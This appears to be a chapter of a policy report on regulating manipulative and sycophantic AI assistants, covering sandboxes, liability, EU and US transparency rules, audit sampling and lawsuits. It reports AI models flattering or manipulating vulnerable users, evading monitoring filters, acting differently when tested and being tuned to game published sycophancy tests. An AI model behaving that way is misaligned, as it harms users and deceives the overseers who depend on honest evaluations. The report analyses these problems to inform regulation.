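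The consequences of a flag matter as much as its accuracy. Blocking 19,980 legitimate answers could do harm, for example if some of them encouraged people to see a doctor. Human review would avoid that, but checking all 20,930 flagged conversations at ten minutes each would take almost 3,500 hours, and strangers would read private conversations about health and money.

The same filter could be more useful for monitoring. If manipulation became ten times as common after an update, the flagged share would rise from 2.1 to 2.9 per cent, which would be easy to detect in a million conversations. The developer could then investigate the update without blocking anyone. The developer should not train the assistant to avoid flags, because in experiments by Williams and colleagues, training with a filter favoured manipulation that the filter missed.

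### Large companies and captured regulators

Compliance has fixed costs, which are a greater burden for small companies. If tests and paperwork cost £2 million a year, a developer with 10 million subscribers pays 20 pence per subscriber, while one with 50,000 pays £40. A rule meant to restrain large companies could therefore protect them from competition.

An exemption for small companies would create a gap, because small models can be persuasive too, as Hackenburg and colleagues found. Governments could instead base the more expensive duties on the number of users, as China does for some of its safety assessments. They could also provide a free standard test, which would reduce the fixed cost for everyone.

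Guerreiro and colleagues describe regulatory capture, in which dominant firms shape policy to serve their interests, as a significant risk for AI. A developer that could lose billions has more reason to send lawyers and engineers to consultations than a customer who might lose €60 has to take part. The regulator may also depend on the industry for access to models and for staff who understand them.

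Regulatory capture can lead to weak rules, or to strict ones that only the largest companies can meet. Licences are particularly vulnerable because officials negotiate with each developer about what counts as enough evidence. A simple ban on an AI system delaying a user who wants to leave gives companies much less to negotiate over. Published reasons for each decision, and tests by people the developer does not pay, would make favouritism easier to detect. The risk would still remain, so a government has reason to prefer simple rules where they are enough.

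### Rules about words

Rules about a chatbot's replies restrict words, and in the United States the First Amendment limits how far the government can regulate speech. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that depend on what someone says, as New York's ban on flattery does. Misleading commercial advertising does not receive the same protection, so the insurer's sales pitch for its own fund is easier to regulate than a chatbot's opinion about immigration. Courts have only begun to consider how far chatbot replies count as protected speech.

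The objection extends beyond American law. An official with the power to decide which political arguments are manipulative could use that power against opponents, and China's rules already combine protection from manipulation with political censorship.

Governments can reduce this danger by regulating how developers train and test their systems, which gives officials fewer opportunities to judge individual statements. A rule against training on users' ratings of medical answers does not favour any opinion, and neither does a duty to test whether a model agrees with whatever a user believes. Developers might still argue that choosing how to train a model is a form of editing, so such rules are not certain to survive in court.

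### A model of testing and approval

Developers and regulators may disagree about how dangerous a system is before anyone has good evidence. Guerreiro and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out what a government should do in that situation. They distinguish *externalities*, which are harms to other people, from *internalities*, which are harms that people do to themselves because they misjudge a product. Manipulation is one of their examples of an internality.

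In the model, a system is worth u to each user, who can also expect to lose i through manipulation. Each additional user does an expected harm e to every one of the N people in society. The number χ (chi) is 1 if the developer suffers this external harm like everyone else, and 0 if it does not. One more user benefits society only if

u − i − (N + χ)e > 0.

Users who do not foresee the manipulation are willing to pay the full u. The developer gains from selling to one more of them if

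u − χe > 0,

and it uses its own, more optimistic estimate of e. The developer's calculation leaves out the harm to its users and nearly all the harm to others.

An example with invented numbers can illustrate the effect of liability. Suppose an assistant is worth £10 to each user, and the developer charges £10 for it. The regulator believes there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant is manipulative and will cost each user £120, and a 90 per cent chance that it is harmless. The expected harm is £12 per user, so releasing the assistant would cost society £2 per user on average.

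If the developer has to pay for all the harm and agrees with the regulator about the risk, it also expects to lose £2 per user and does not release the assistant to everyone. But if it thinks the chance of manipulation is only 5 per cent, it expects to pay £6 and make a profit of £4, so it releases the assistant to everyone. Limited funds cause a similar problem. If the developer cannot pay more than the £10 it earned from each user, it expects to pay only £1, even if it agrees with the regulator.

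The regulator could charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm, but Guerreiro and colleagues show that the right tax also depends on the developer's beliefs, which the regulator cannot observe. An optimistic developer would claim to be pessimistic to pay less.

One proposed solution is a two-stage procedure. The regulator first decides whether to allow a full release or only a trial with a small number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to approve a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because the limit applies regardless.

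The table continues the example with a million potential users over two years. The assumptions are that a year of use by 10,000 people reveals whether the assistant is manipulative, and that the regulator then allows it only if it is harmless.

| Policy | First year | Second year | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release to everyone, withdraw if harmful | 1,000,000 × −£2 | 0.9 × 1,000,000 × £10 | £7 million |
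| Trial with 10,000 users, then decide | 10,000 × −£2 | 0.9 × 1,000,000 × £10 | £8.98 million |

The trial does best because it produces the same information as a full release while exposing far fewer people to harm. If the assistant turns out to be manipulative, its users lose £1.2 million instead of £120 million. A ban prevents that loss but deprives users of an assistant that is probably harmless.

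Neither the trial nor the approval is enough by itself. If the law required only a trial, a developer that didn't bear the harm could still release an assistant that the trial had shown to be manipulative. Without a trial, the regulator would have to decide whether to approve the assistant using the same poor evidence it had at the start.

### Why an earlier version favoured liability

In the 2023 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues instead found that regulatory approval was not enough and recommended compulsory testing combined with liability. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* (2024), a summary for general readers, describes that older result.

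The two versions differ in what the developer decides. In the 2023 model, the developer first chooses how novel to make its system, and more novel systems carry more uncertain risks. Approval keeps the worst systems off the market. But the developer bears little of the harm from those that pass, so it still chooses a riskier design than society would want. Liability gives it a reason to choose a safer one. In the 2026 model, the developer has a finished system and decides only how many people get it and at what price. The regulator can control the number of users directly, so approval after a trial is enough.

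In the earlier model, a trial reveals the harm perfectly, so the developer knows what it would have to pay. In the current model, a trial leaves some uncertainty, so an optimistic developer can still underestimate its future payments.

For manipulation, the older model includes a decision that the newer one omits, which is the choice to train on thumbs-up ratings before there is a finished system to test. A trial and approval can keep a manipulative assistant off the market, but liability may still help discourage a developer from building one. Guerreiro and colleagues themselves say that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, have little disagreement with them, and actually have to pay damages.

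The 2026 paper is a preprint, and its conclusion depends heavily on whose beliefs are right. It judges every policy by the regulator's beliefs and assumes that developers are more optimistic than society. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the same procedure will keep systems from people who would benefit from them. The model also omits the fixed costs of a trial and regulatory capture, although the paper mentions compliance costs and capture as problems in practice.

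### Sandboxes in practice

Regulators call a controlled trial of this kind a *regulatory sandbox*. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since followed. The original purpose of a sandbox was to let companies test new products without immediately facing every normal rule. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a sandbox instead restricts a product that the company would otherwise sell to everyone.

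The EU's sandboxes are closer to the British idea. Article 57 of the AI Act requires member states to set them up, but developers choose whether to apply. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists attractiveness to developers as one of three challenges, along with the authorities' capacity and coordination between them. A developer that suspects its assistant is manipulative has little reason to apply, so a voluntary sandbox may miss the systems that most need a trial.

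Developers sometimes limit a release without being told to. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026, as a trial intended to learn about risks. In their model, developers run voluntary trials only when they would suffer from the harm themselves. It is plausible that a developer would suffer from the harm caused by an AI system with dangerous hacking abilities, but much less plausible when the system manipulates the developer's customers.

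A sandbox trial of the subscription assistant would also have to measure more than user approval, which is what OpenAI's A/B test measured. It would have to test whether users followed bad advice and whether they still endorsed their decisions after seeing the evidence. The trial would need to be large enough to include a useful number of vulnerable users. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a trial with 100 people would include about two of them, compared with about 200 in a trial with 10,000. Even a large trial would not reveal the cost of poor pension advice within a year, so the regulator would have to judge the advice before its consequences were known.

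The limit can change over time. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a theoretical paper on sandboxes, recommends raising or lowering it only as the regulator becomes more or less confident that a product is safe. The assistant's limit might rise from 10,000 users to 100,000 after good results and return to 10,000 if a new version flattered more people. Tying the limit to evidence would also give the regulator less room to grant favours.

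### Requiring companies to manage their own risks

A government can also require developers to write and follow a plan for controlling their risks, an approach called *management-based regulation*. Food safety law works this way in many countries. A company that makes ready meals has to identify where contamination could occur, choose controls such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keep records that inspectors can check. The EU AI Act has a similar requirement for systems it classes as high-risk, a category that often excludes general assistants.

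In its plan, the developer of the subscription assistant might identify training on ratings as a source of flattery in health advice. It could then exclude those ratings from training, test each version for flattery and ask a sample of users a month later whether they regretted following the assistant's advice. Another developer might choose different controls. The inspector would check whether the controls addressed the danger and whether the company had used them.

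This approach uses the developer's knowledge, and a company can revise its plan faster than a legislature can revise a law. Before OpenAI's GPT-4o update, such a plan would have listed sycophancy as a known danger but included no launch test for it, and an inspector could have asked why the test was missing.

The drawback is that a company can produce an impressive plan without changing much. It might classify flattery as a minor risk, choose a test that its assistant easily passes, or overrule its expert testers, as OpenAI did. A regulator could require the plan to name someone with the authority to stop a launch, and could fine a company that ignored its own controls. The regulator would still need to know whether the company had described its system truthfully. Stanford HAI recommends that companies report harmful incidents and that outside auditors work under government supervision, so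 that officials can check the industry's claims without hiring many more staff.

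## What transparency requirements reveal and what they miss

A regulator can check a company's claims about an AI system only with reliable information about what the system does. Transparency requirements oblige companies to supply such information, but a disclosure that helps one reader may be useless to another. A user wants to know whether to trust an answer, a regulator has to decide whether a product should stay on the market, and an auditor looks for faults that the company missed or concealed.

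### A notice that the speaker is a machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required developers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system. In its press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), the European Commission promises that this and related duties will reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation". The guidelines, which the European Commission (2026) published on 20 July, give the notice the narrower purpose of helping people make informed decisions about a system's answers, rely on it less blindly and adjust their trust. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission wants them to shape how national authorities enforce the duty, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

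Developers can choose the form of the notice, but it must be clear and appear no later than the first exchange. It cannot be just a line in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark, a general statement that a website uses AI, or a vague name such as "assistant". The subscription assistant would therefore need more than its name, such as a banner beside the text box.

One prominent notice is usually enough. The European Commission expects periodic reminders where users are vulnerable, might become attached to the system, or are more likely to be misled, as with health, insurance and financial advice. The subscription assistant gives all three kinds of advice, so its developer should probably build in reminders, but the Commission warns that people stop noticing banners that appear too often. The assistant must also identify itself when a user asks what it is or seems confused.

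A developer can omit the notice if it is obvious that the user is talking to an AI. The Commission restricts this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt, such as a coding tool available only to professional programmers. An assistant for the general public does not qualify, because children, elderly people and others who may be less familiar with AI can use it.

The duty also applies only to direct interaction. If an employee in the insurer's call centre passes on the assistant's suggestions, nobody has to tell the customer that a machine wrote the sales pitch. An AI agent that writes to people on someone's behalf has to disclose more than a chatbot does, since the Commission also wants it to identify the person it acts for.

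Other duties in Article 50 matter more for public debate than for private advice. Developers must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, and since 2 December 2026 this has applied to systems that were on the market before August. Deployers must label deep fakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed the text. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from the labelling duty, even if they post a deep fake on social media.

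These duties would have done little to help the man who stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets. He knew he was talking to a machine, but not that it praised him because praise had earned thumbs-up ratings. Article 50 does not require anyone to tell him that. The Commission points out that a system with a perfect notice can still break the ban on manipulation.

### Twelve states and their chatbots

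American states have concentrated on chatbots that offer companionship. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compared the laws that twelve states had passed by 1 September. Those of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. (The New York law is separate from the state's later ban on certain features for children.)

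All twelve laws require a chatbot's provider to tell users clearly that they are communicating with an AI system. Some require only a notice at the start, while others require repeated or permanent notices. Washington's law also requires providers to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human to any user, whereas several other states require this only when the user is a child. Every state on the list requires providers to have a procedure for recognising users who express suicidal thoughts and referring them to help, and some require providers to publish it.

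Most of the laws cover only chatbots that seem human and maintain a relationship over several conversations. Five states use broader definitions, but all of these except Hawaii exempt chatbots that serve business purposes. Many customer-service assistants will therefore fall outside these laws, even when they give advice that could cost a customer her savings.

The interval between reminders matters for someone who talks to a companion all evening. According to TechInformed's *California passes SB 243 first child safety rules for AI chatbots*, California's first law on the subject required a reminder to children every three hours. A child who sends a message every two minutes would receive about 90 replies between reminders. A new California law replaces this rule with several others, including periodic notices in age-appropriate language.

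### Whether labels weaken persuasion

If people discounted messages from AI, labelling those messages as AI-generated would protect them, even if the label disclosed nothing about the system's training. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. GPT-4o wrote four messages, each supporting a different policy, on geoengineering, imported medicines, pay for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. Each participant read one. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

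Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label hardly changed this effect, although 94.6 per cent of the people who saw the label believed it.

| Comparison | Difference in persuasion | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 points | −1.73 to +1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 points | −2.89 to +0.80 |
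| AI label against human label, only people who believed the label | −1.82 points | −3.74 to +0.10 |

The first row is the most relevant to policy, because a labelling law would mark AI text and leave human text unlabelled. The label could still have a small effect: at the lower end of the interval, it would remove 1.73 of the 9.74 points of persuasion, a little under a fifth. Labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they wanted to share it.

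Age may be an exception. The paper's abstract describes the result as robust across age groups, but its results section reports that older participants responded about 3 points less favourably to the AI label than to the human expert label. Because the comparison was with a human expert label rather than no label, it does not establish that adding an AI label to unlabelled text would protect older readers.

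The experiment used the kind of message that a label is least likely to weaken. Gallegos and colleagues asked the model for evidence and expert endorsements, chose policies on which few people have firm opinions, and corrected factual errors. They suggest that readers may find logical, factual writing credible whoever produces it, but might discount personal stories from a machine. A good warning would also lower trust in bad advice without lowering trust in good advice. Because the messages were accurate, the study does not show whether a label helps people resist false ones.

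Other experiments have produced mixed results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI author instead of a human, especially a human expert. In another, people disliked vaccine messages more if they thought a machine rather than a health authority had written them. But in a third, disclosure made people think less of the adviser's competence without changing their opinion of the advice or their intention to follow it. The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things, since a reader can rate an argument as weak and still move towards its conclusion.

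The survey reports that disclosing AI authorship made little difference when messages matched the reader's personality. If that result holds more widely, the labels required by law will be least effective against messages that AI systems tailor to individuals. In the study of flattery by Cheng and colleagues, endorsement of bad behaviour likewise affected people about equally whether they believed it came from a human or an AI system.

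The case for labels as protection against persuasion is weak, but a notice still corrects a false belief about who is speaking. Someone who learns that a new friend is software may decide to spend her time differently. These experiments provide little evidence about how reminders affect people who are attached to a companion, because no participant had known the author for months.

### Which model, and which instructions

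Tarsney argues that laws that only distinguish humans from bots require too little. His proposal, "extreme transparency", would add to AI-generated content the exact model version, the prompt that produced the text, and the complete output before anyone edited it. Readers could retrieve this information by scanning a code.

If the insurer disclosed its prompt, customers could see the instruction to mention the company's own savings fund and understand why the sales pitch included it. In politics, disclosing the original output would matter more, because a campaign might quote a balanced answer selectively.

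The prompt would reveal much less about the praise for stopping medication. That conversation contained only the man's message and some harmless standing instructions, because the tendency to flatter came from training. Knowing which model replied is more useful here. A single compliment is little evidence, but if thousands of people can attribute replies to the same version, researchers can find out whether it flatters more than its predecessor. Tarsney acknowledges that frequent updates make this harder, because a developer may replace a version before anyone has collected enough of its output. He suggests that regulators could require public testing of every version before release, much like crash tests for cars.

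Few users would read a prompt several pages long before acting on advice about a rash. Tarsney therefore wants *defensive systems*, separate AI programs that check what other systems write and add missing context. Such a program might mention the cheaper fund and its award beside the sales pitch. It could also keep a record of companies and models that regularly mislead people. Governments might run these programs and charge the companies they monitor, or charities might offer them as browser extensions.

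Tarsney also discusses the suggestion that users question the assistant itself, but considers it insufficient. A customer could ask whether she would change her mind about the fund after a day of independent research, and an honest system would then have to mention the alternatives. But people often don't know they need to ask, and a capable system might discourage the question or answer it misleadingly.

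The defensive systems need to be accurate, so developers must first reduce invented facts. Whoever trains them also gains influence over what millions of people read, and Tarsney would make the systems compulsory only with strong assurances of political neutrality. If a developer trained a defensive system on users' ratings of its comments, those comments could end up pleasing readers more than informing them, which would reproduce the original problem.

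Transparency requirements are also difficult to enforce. Text watermarks are hard to make permanent, and a few sentences may be too short for a watermark to hold a whole prompt. Tarsney thinks it is more promising for AI companies to keep records of their models' output that others can check suspicious text against. This works while a few companies control the capable models, but someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer keeps no such records unless they choose to.

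Disclosing prompts raises a privacy problem. A customer who forwards an assistant's advice to her brother might not want him to see the medical history she typed to get it. A workable rule would have to separate the company's instructions, which the public has good reason to see, from the user's messages.

### What the largest developers report in Europe

Regulators can demand information that no user would have time to study. The EU AI Act imposes additional duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced models. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice sets out one way to fulfil these duties. The expert chairs who led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

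Every signatory to the code must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and *harmful manipulation*. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. It singles out long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

Before releasing a model, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report. It has to contain:

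- a general description of the model, its training method and its data, and how these differ from the company's other models
- the instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts
- the results of all relevant tests, with an explanation of the tasks and the scoring
- at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks
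- the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

Disclosure to officials is far more useful than a notice on a screen. An official who reads that a company has added users' ratings to its training can ask how it tested for flattery. She can use the examples to judge whether the replies the company scored as harmless really are. The developer must also report serious incidents, within 10 days if it suspects its model led to a death and within 15 days for serious harm to someone's mental or physical health.

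The definition of harmful manipulation fits unintended flattery poorly. The word "strategic" suggests a plan, and a model that misleads one user in fifty about their medication is not obviously targeting a large population. Under the code, developers are also supposed to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public mental health, so a conscientious company would include flattery anyway. A less conscientious one could test only whether its model can write political propaganda.

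Updates are another weak point. A developer must revise its report before releasing a deliberate change only if it has reason to think the change materially undermines its earlier justification. OpenAI's automated tests of its flattering GPT-4o update looked fine, so a company in the same position today might sincerely conclude that it had nothing to revise. The code also requires a new report on a developer's most capable models at least every six months unless little has changed, but the GPT-4o update spread in a few days.

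The code covers models, not the products other companies build with them. If a small firm took a large developer's model and trained it further on thumbs-up ratings from insurance customers, the large developer's report would describe the model as it was before this training. The small firm might then have the most relevant evidence but no duty to report it.

### What the public can read

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Under the code, developers publish a summary of their reports when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full list of test questions would help a company train its model to pass, but a summary can also leave out the result that matters.

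Suppose the developer of the subscription assistant tests it on 1,000 simulated users, of whom 20 are vulnerable. The assistant manipulates 15 of those 20 and nobody else. A published summary could truthfully report that 1.5 per cent of simulated users were manipulated, even though the rate among vulnerable users was 75 per cent. Journalists and customers could discover this only if the developer had identified the right groups beforehand and published separate results for them.

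California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. It concentrates on catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Only certain causes count, such as help with weapons or a model that evades its developer's control. Bad financial advice to a million customers does not count, even if their losses exceed $1 billion. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 without publishing any measurements of how much its models flatter users.

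Publication lets outsiders hold a company to its statements. If a developer announces that it tests every version for sycophancy, a former employee or a court can later compare that statement with the company's records. Precise claims are also easier for the FTC to act against if they prove deceptive.

### Companies that mark their own work

In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026), Luca Belli, who helped found Twitter's team for ethics and transparency in machine learning, objects that SB 53 and the EU AI Act both depend mainly on self-assessment. The company chooses the method, runs the test, decides what counts as harmful and publishes the results, and nobody else has to confirm them.

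This description fits SB 53 but is too harsh on the European code, which generally requires signatories to involve independent evaluators. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, one for models that are similarly safe to a model that has already complied and one for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Developers must also give some outside evaluators free access to a released model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. They can normally delay an evaluator's publication by no more than 30 working days.

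Belli's criticism remains strong on one point, which is that each company still proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk under the European Commission's code. An evaluator might confirm that a model manipulates 3 per cent of test users, but the company alone would have decided that 5 per cent was tolerable. Belli contrasts this with European food law, under which legislators define what is safe, businesses document their procedures, and public authorities take samples.

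Companies can also withdraw access that they give voluntarily. Belli recalls that in 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Facebook's owner Meta closed a public research tool in 2024. The EU's Digital Services Act has since given researchers a legal right to data from large platforms. Chatbots are harder to study from outside than social media because each conversation is visible only to the user and the company. Without the company's help, researchers have to ask users to donate their conversations.

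On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119. According to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*, it is the first law in the country to require independent child safety audits and annual risk assessments for companion chatbots. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, as the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports.

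Before offering a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company that admits children must document a risk assessment and the measures it has taken against the risks it found. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that every operator must also determine users' ages or treat all of them as children. The law keeps California's exemptions for customer service and certain other business chatbots, so it probably would not require an audit of the insurer's assistant. Even for companion chatbots, an independent auditor will find targeted manipulation only if she examines enough conversations of the right kind.

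### How many conversations an auditor must read

Training can teach a model to manipulate a small minority, as Williams and colleagues found when only 2 per cent of their simulated users were vulnerable. Suppose a real assistant does the same, and an auditor reads conversations at random, one from each user. Each has a 98 per cent chance of coming from someone whom the assistant treats properly. The chance that *n* conversations all come from such people is

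0.98ⁿ.

For 50 conversations, this is about 0.36. An auditor who reads 50 conversations therefore has a 36 per cent chance of not coming across a single targeted user. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, she needs 0.98ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3,

or 149 conversations. Five conversations, the minimum number of examples from each test under the EU code, would include a targeted user less than 10 per cent of the time. Those examples come from tests, however, which may provoke manipulation more often than ordinary use does.

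The figure of 149 holds only if every conversation with a targeted user contains manipulation and the auditor always recognises it, and neither is likely. The assistant may manipulate a lonely man only when he talks about his family, and he may mostly ask about recipes. An auditor can spot praise for stopping medication, but she will not notice that an assistant left out a cheaper fund unless she knows the market. The table gives the number of conversations she needs for a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one case.

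| Conditions, with 2 per cent of users targeted | Detectable share | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| All their conversations are manipulative, and the auditor recognises every case | 2% | 149 |
| All are manipulative, and she recognises half | 1% | 299 |
| A quarter are manipulative, and she recognises every case | 0.5% | 598 |
| A quarter are manipulative, and she recognises half | 0.25% | 1,197 |

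As a rule of thumb, the number of conversations a reviewer must read is 3 divided by the share in which the problem is detectable. Reading 1,197 conversations at ten minutes each would take about 200 hours, which is feasible for a large developer or a regulator but not for a volunteer.

The sample also has to be random. Three hundred conversations from ten enthusiastic customers only show how the assistant treats those ten people. The auditor, not the company, needs to select the conversations, because the company may leave out embarrassing ones. Donated conversations have a subtler bias, because someone who is dependent on a chatbot may not want strangers to read what he told it. If vulnerable users are half as likely to donate as other users, they make up about 1 per cent of the sample instead of 2 per cent, and the auditor needs nearly 300 conversations even under the most favourable conditions.

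One bad reply does not prove that the assistant targets anyone. A sample of 149 would contain about three targeted users on average, too few to distinguish a pattern from an occasional mistake. It is more efficient to put the same questions to the assistant under different user profiles. An auditor might describe 50 users as isolated and trusting and another 50 as independent, with otherwise identical messages. If the assistant endorsed harmful plans for 20 of the first group and two of the second, she would have good evidence of targeting after 100 conversations.

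Such a test finds only the differences that the auditor thinks to look for. In one version of the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the clue to a user's vulnerability was a preference for red over blue, which an auditor would have had no reason to include in her test profiles. She therefore also needs records of real conversations. If the company lets her sort them by user rating, she can start with the highest-rated replies, where manipulation that pleases users should be more common than in a random sample.

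Another advantage of real records is that they show how a model behaved before the auditor arrived. A model may behave differently when it can detect that someone is testing it, a possibility the European code includes in its definition of deception. But these records are also private conversations, perhaps about an illness or a marriage, so a law that gives auditors access has to restrict what auditors may keep and whom they may tell.

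### When the published test becomes the target

A high public test score attracts customers and reassures regulators, so developers have a reason to raise it. But the score is a proxy, like thumbs-up ratings, and it can rise without the assistant becoming more honest.

The crudest way to improve a test score is to train on the published questions. The assistant learns not to praise people who plan to stop taking blood-pressure tablets, but still praises those who plan to stop taking insulin. A company can also train against the program that scores the answers. If that program penalises compliments, training will favour replies that encourage the same decision in a neutral tone. The model trained by Williams and colleagues likewise did better on standard sycophancy tests after safety training but remained harmful to vulnerable users.

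A developer can get a misleading score just by choosing which version of an assistant to release. Suppose it tests 20 versions on 100 conversations each, and every version has a 10 per cent chance of flattering the user in any conversation. There is about a 70 per cent probability that at least one version will, by chance, flatter users in five conversations or fewer. If the developer releases that version and publishes its result, flattery will appear to have fallen by at least half, though the true rate is still 10 per cent.

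An auditor can expose this by testing the released version on 100 new conversations, about ten of which should again show flattery. Requiring companies to disclose how many versions they tested, and all the results, would also help. The auditor should also compare test results from before release with what happens afterwards. Even a survey of users a month later would be a proxy, since people may never learn that a cheaper fund existed, but a developer would find it harder to improve the survey's results without giving better advice.

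## Making developers responsible for harm

An audit record can show that a company knew its assistant flattered people who asked about their medication, but to get compensation, a victim needs a legal claim and evidence that satisfies a court. Courts developed most of the rules for people who chose their actions and machines that worked as designed, so the rules are hard to apply to behaviour that an AI system learned.

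### What a claimant must prove

Suppose the man who stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets after the subscription assistant praised his plan has a stroke a month later. American law offers three main ways to hold the developer responsible, although the details vary by state.

In a *negligence* claim, he must prove that the developer owed him a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, that this lack of care caused his stroke, and that he suffered a loss. In a *product liability* claim, he must prove that the assistant is a product, that its design or warnings were defective, and that the defect injured him. In principle he does not have to prove the developer was careless, but many courts ask whether a safer design was feasible, which raises similar questions.

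*Consumer-protection law* covers misleading and unfair business practices. A state's attorney general can usually sue without proving that a particular person came to harm.

These routes do not normally require proof that the developer wanted the man to stop his treatment. The table shows where unintended, learned behaviour still causes problems.

| Issue | Difficulty | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
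| Intent | Nobody chose the praise | Usually unnecessary, except for claims of deliberate wrongdoing |
| Foreseeability | The developer did not predict this reply | Published experiments, internal warnings, earlier incidents |
| Defect | Nobody can point to a faulty part | A version with different training that flatters less |
| Causation | He might have stopped anyway | The conversation, and comparisons between versions |
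| Division of blame | Several parties shaped the reply | Training records, the deployer's instructions, contracts |

Claimants may be able to prove a defect in a model's training even though they cannot read its internal workings. When OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, it restored the previous version within days, so a claimant could argue that a safer design already existed. An isolated error, such as an outdated tax deadline, is harder to call a defect because every available model makes errors.

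### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had been talking to characters on Character.AI, Character Technologies' companion app. Her claims included negligence, product liability, wrongful death and breach of Florida's consumer-protection law, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*.

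The defendants asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies as speech. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. According to Courthouse News, she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

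Some headlines made the ruling sound more final than it was. The law firm Akin titled its article *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), but Conway limited her statement to "this stage" of the case. MLex reported that she wanted evidence before deciding. According to the Free Speech Center, she also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", so it could still make a free-speech argument later.

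Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, Legal Newsline reported. She let the product liability claims proceed so far as they concerned faults in the app rather than ideas its characters expressed. A missing age check is clearly a fault and a character's opinion about death is clearly an idea, but a learned tendency to flatter is harder to classify because it consists of choosing some words over others. A claimant would therefore do better to challenge the decision to train on ratings than a particular sentence.

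The parties settled before trial, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, so other judges need not follow it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company said that any identifiable cause lay at least partly in Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

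OpenAI's argument that this use was unforeseeable will be difficult to sustain if the court defines the harm broadly. To be liable for negligence, a company generally must have been able to foresee the kind of harm that occurred, but not the exact conversation. A company with hundreds of millions of users can expect some of them to be teenagers in distress. The Raines would still have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care for such users and that ChatGPT caused this death.

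OpenAI has a stronger argument about foreseeability where a user commits a crime against someone else. Victims and relatives have sued it over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also denies that ChatGPT is a product (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). After the claimants amended their suits, the company again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

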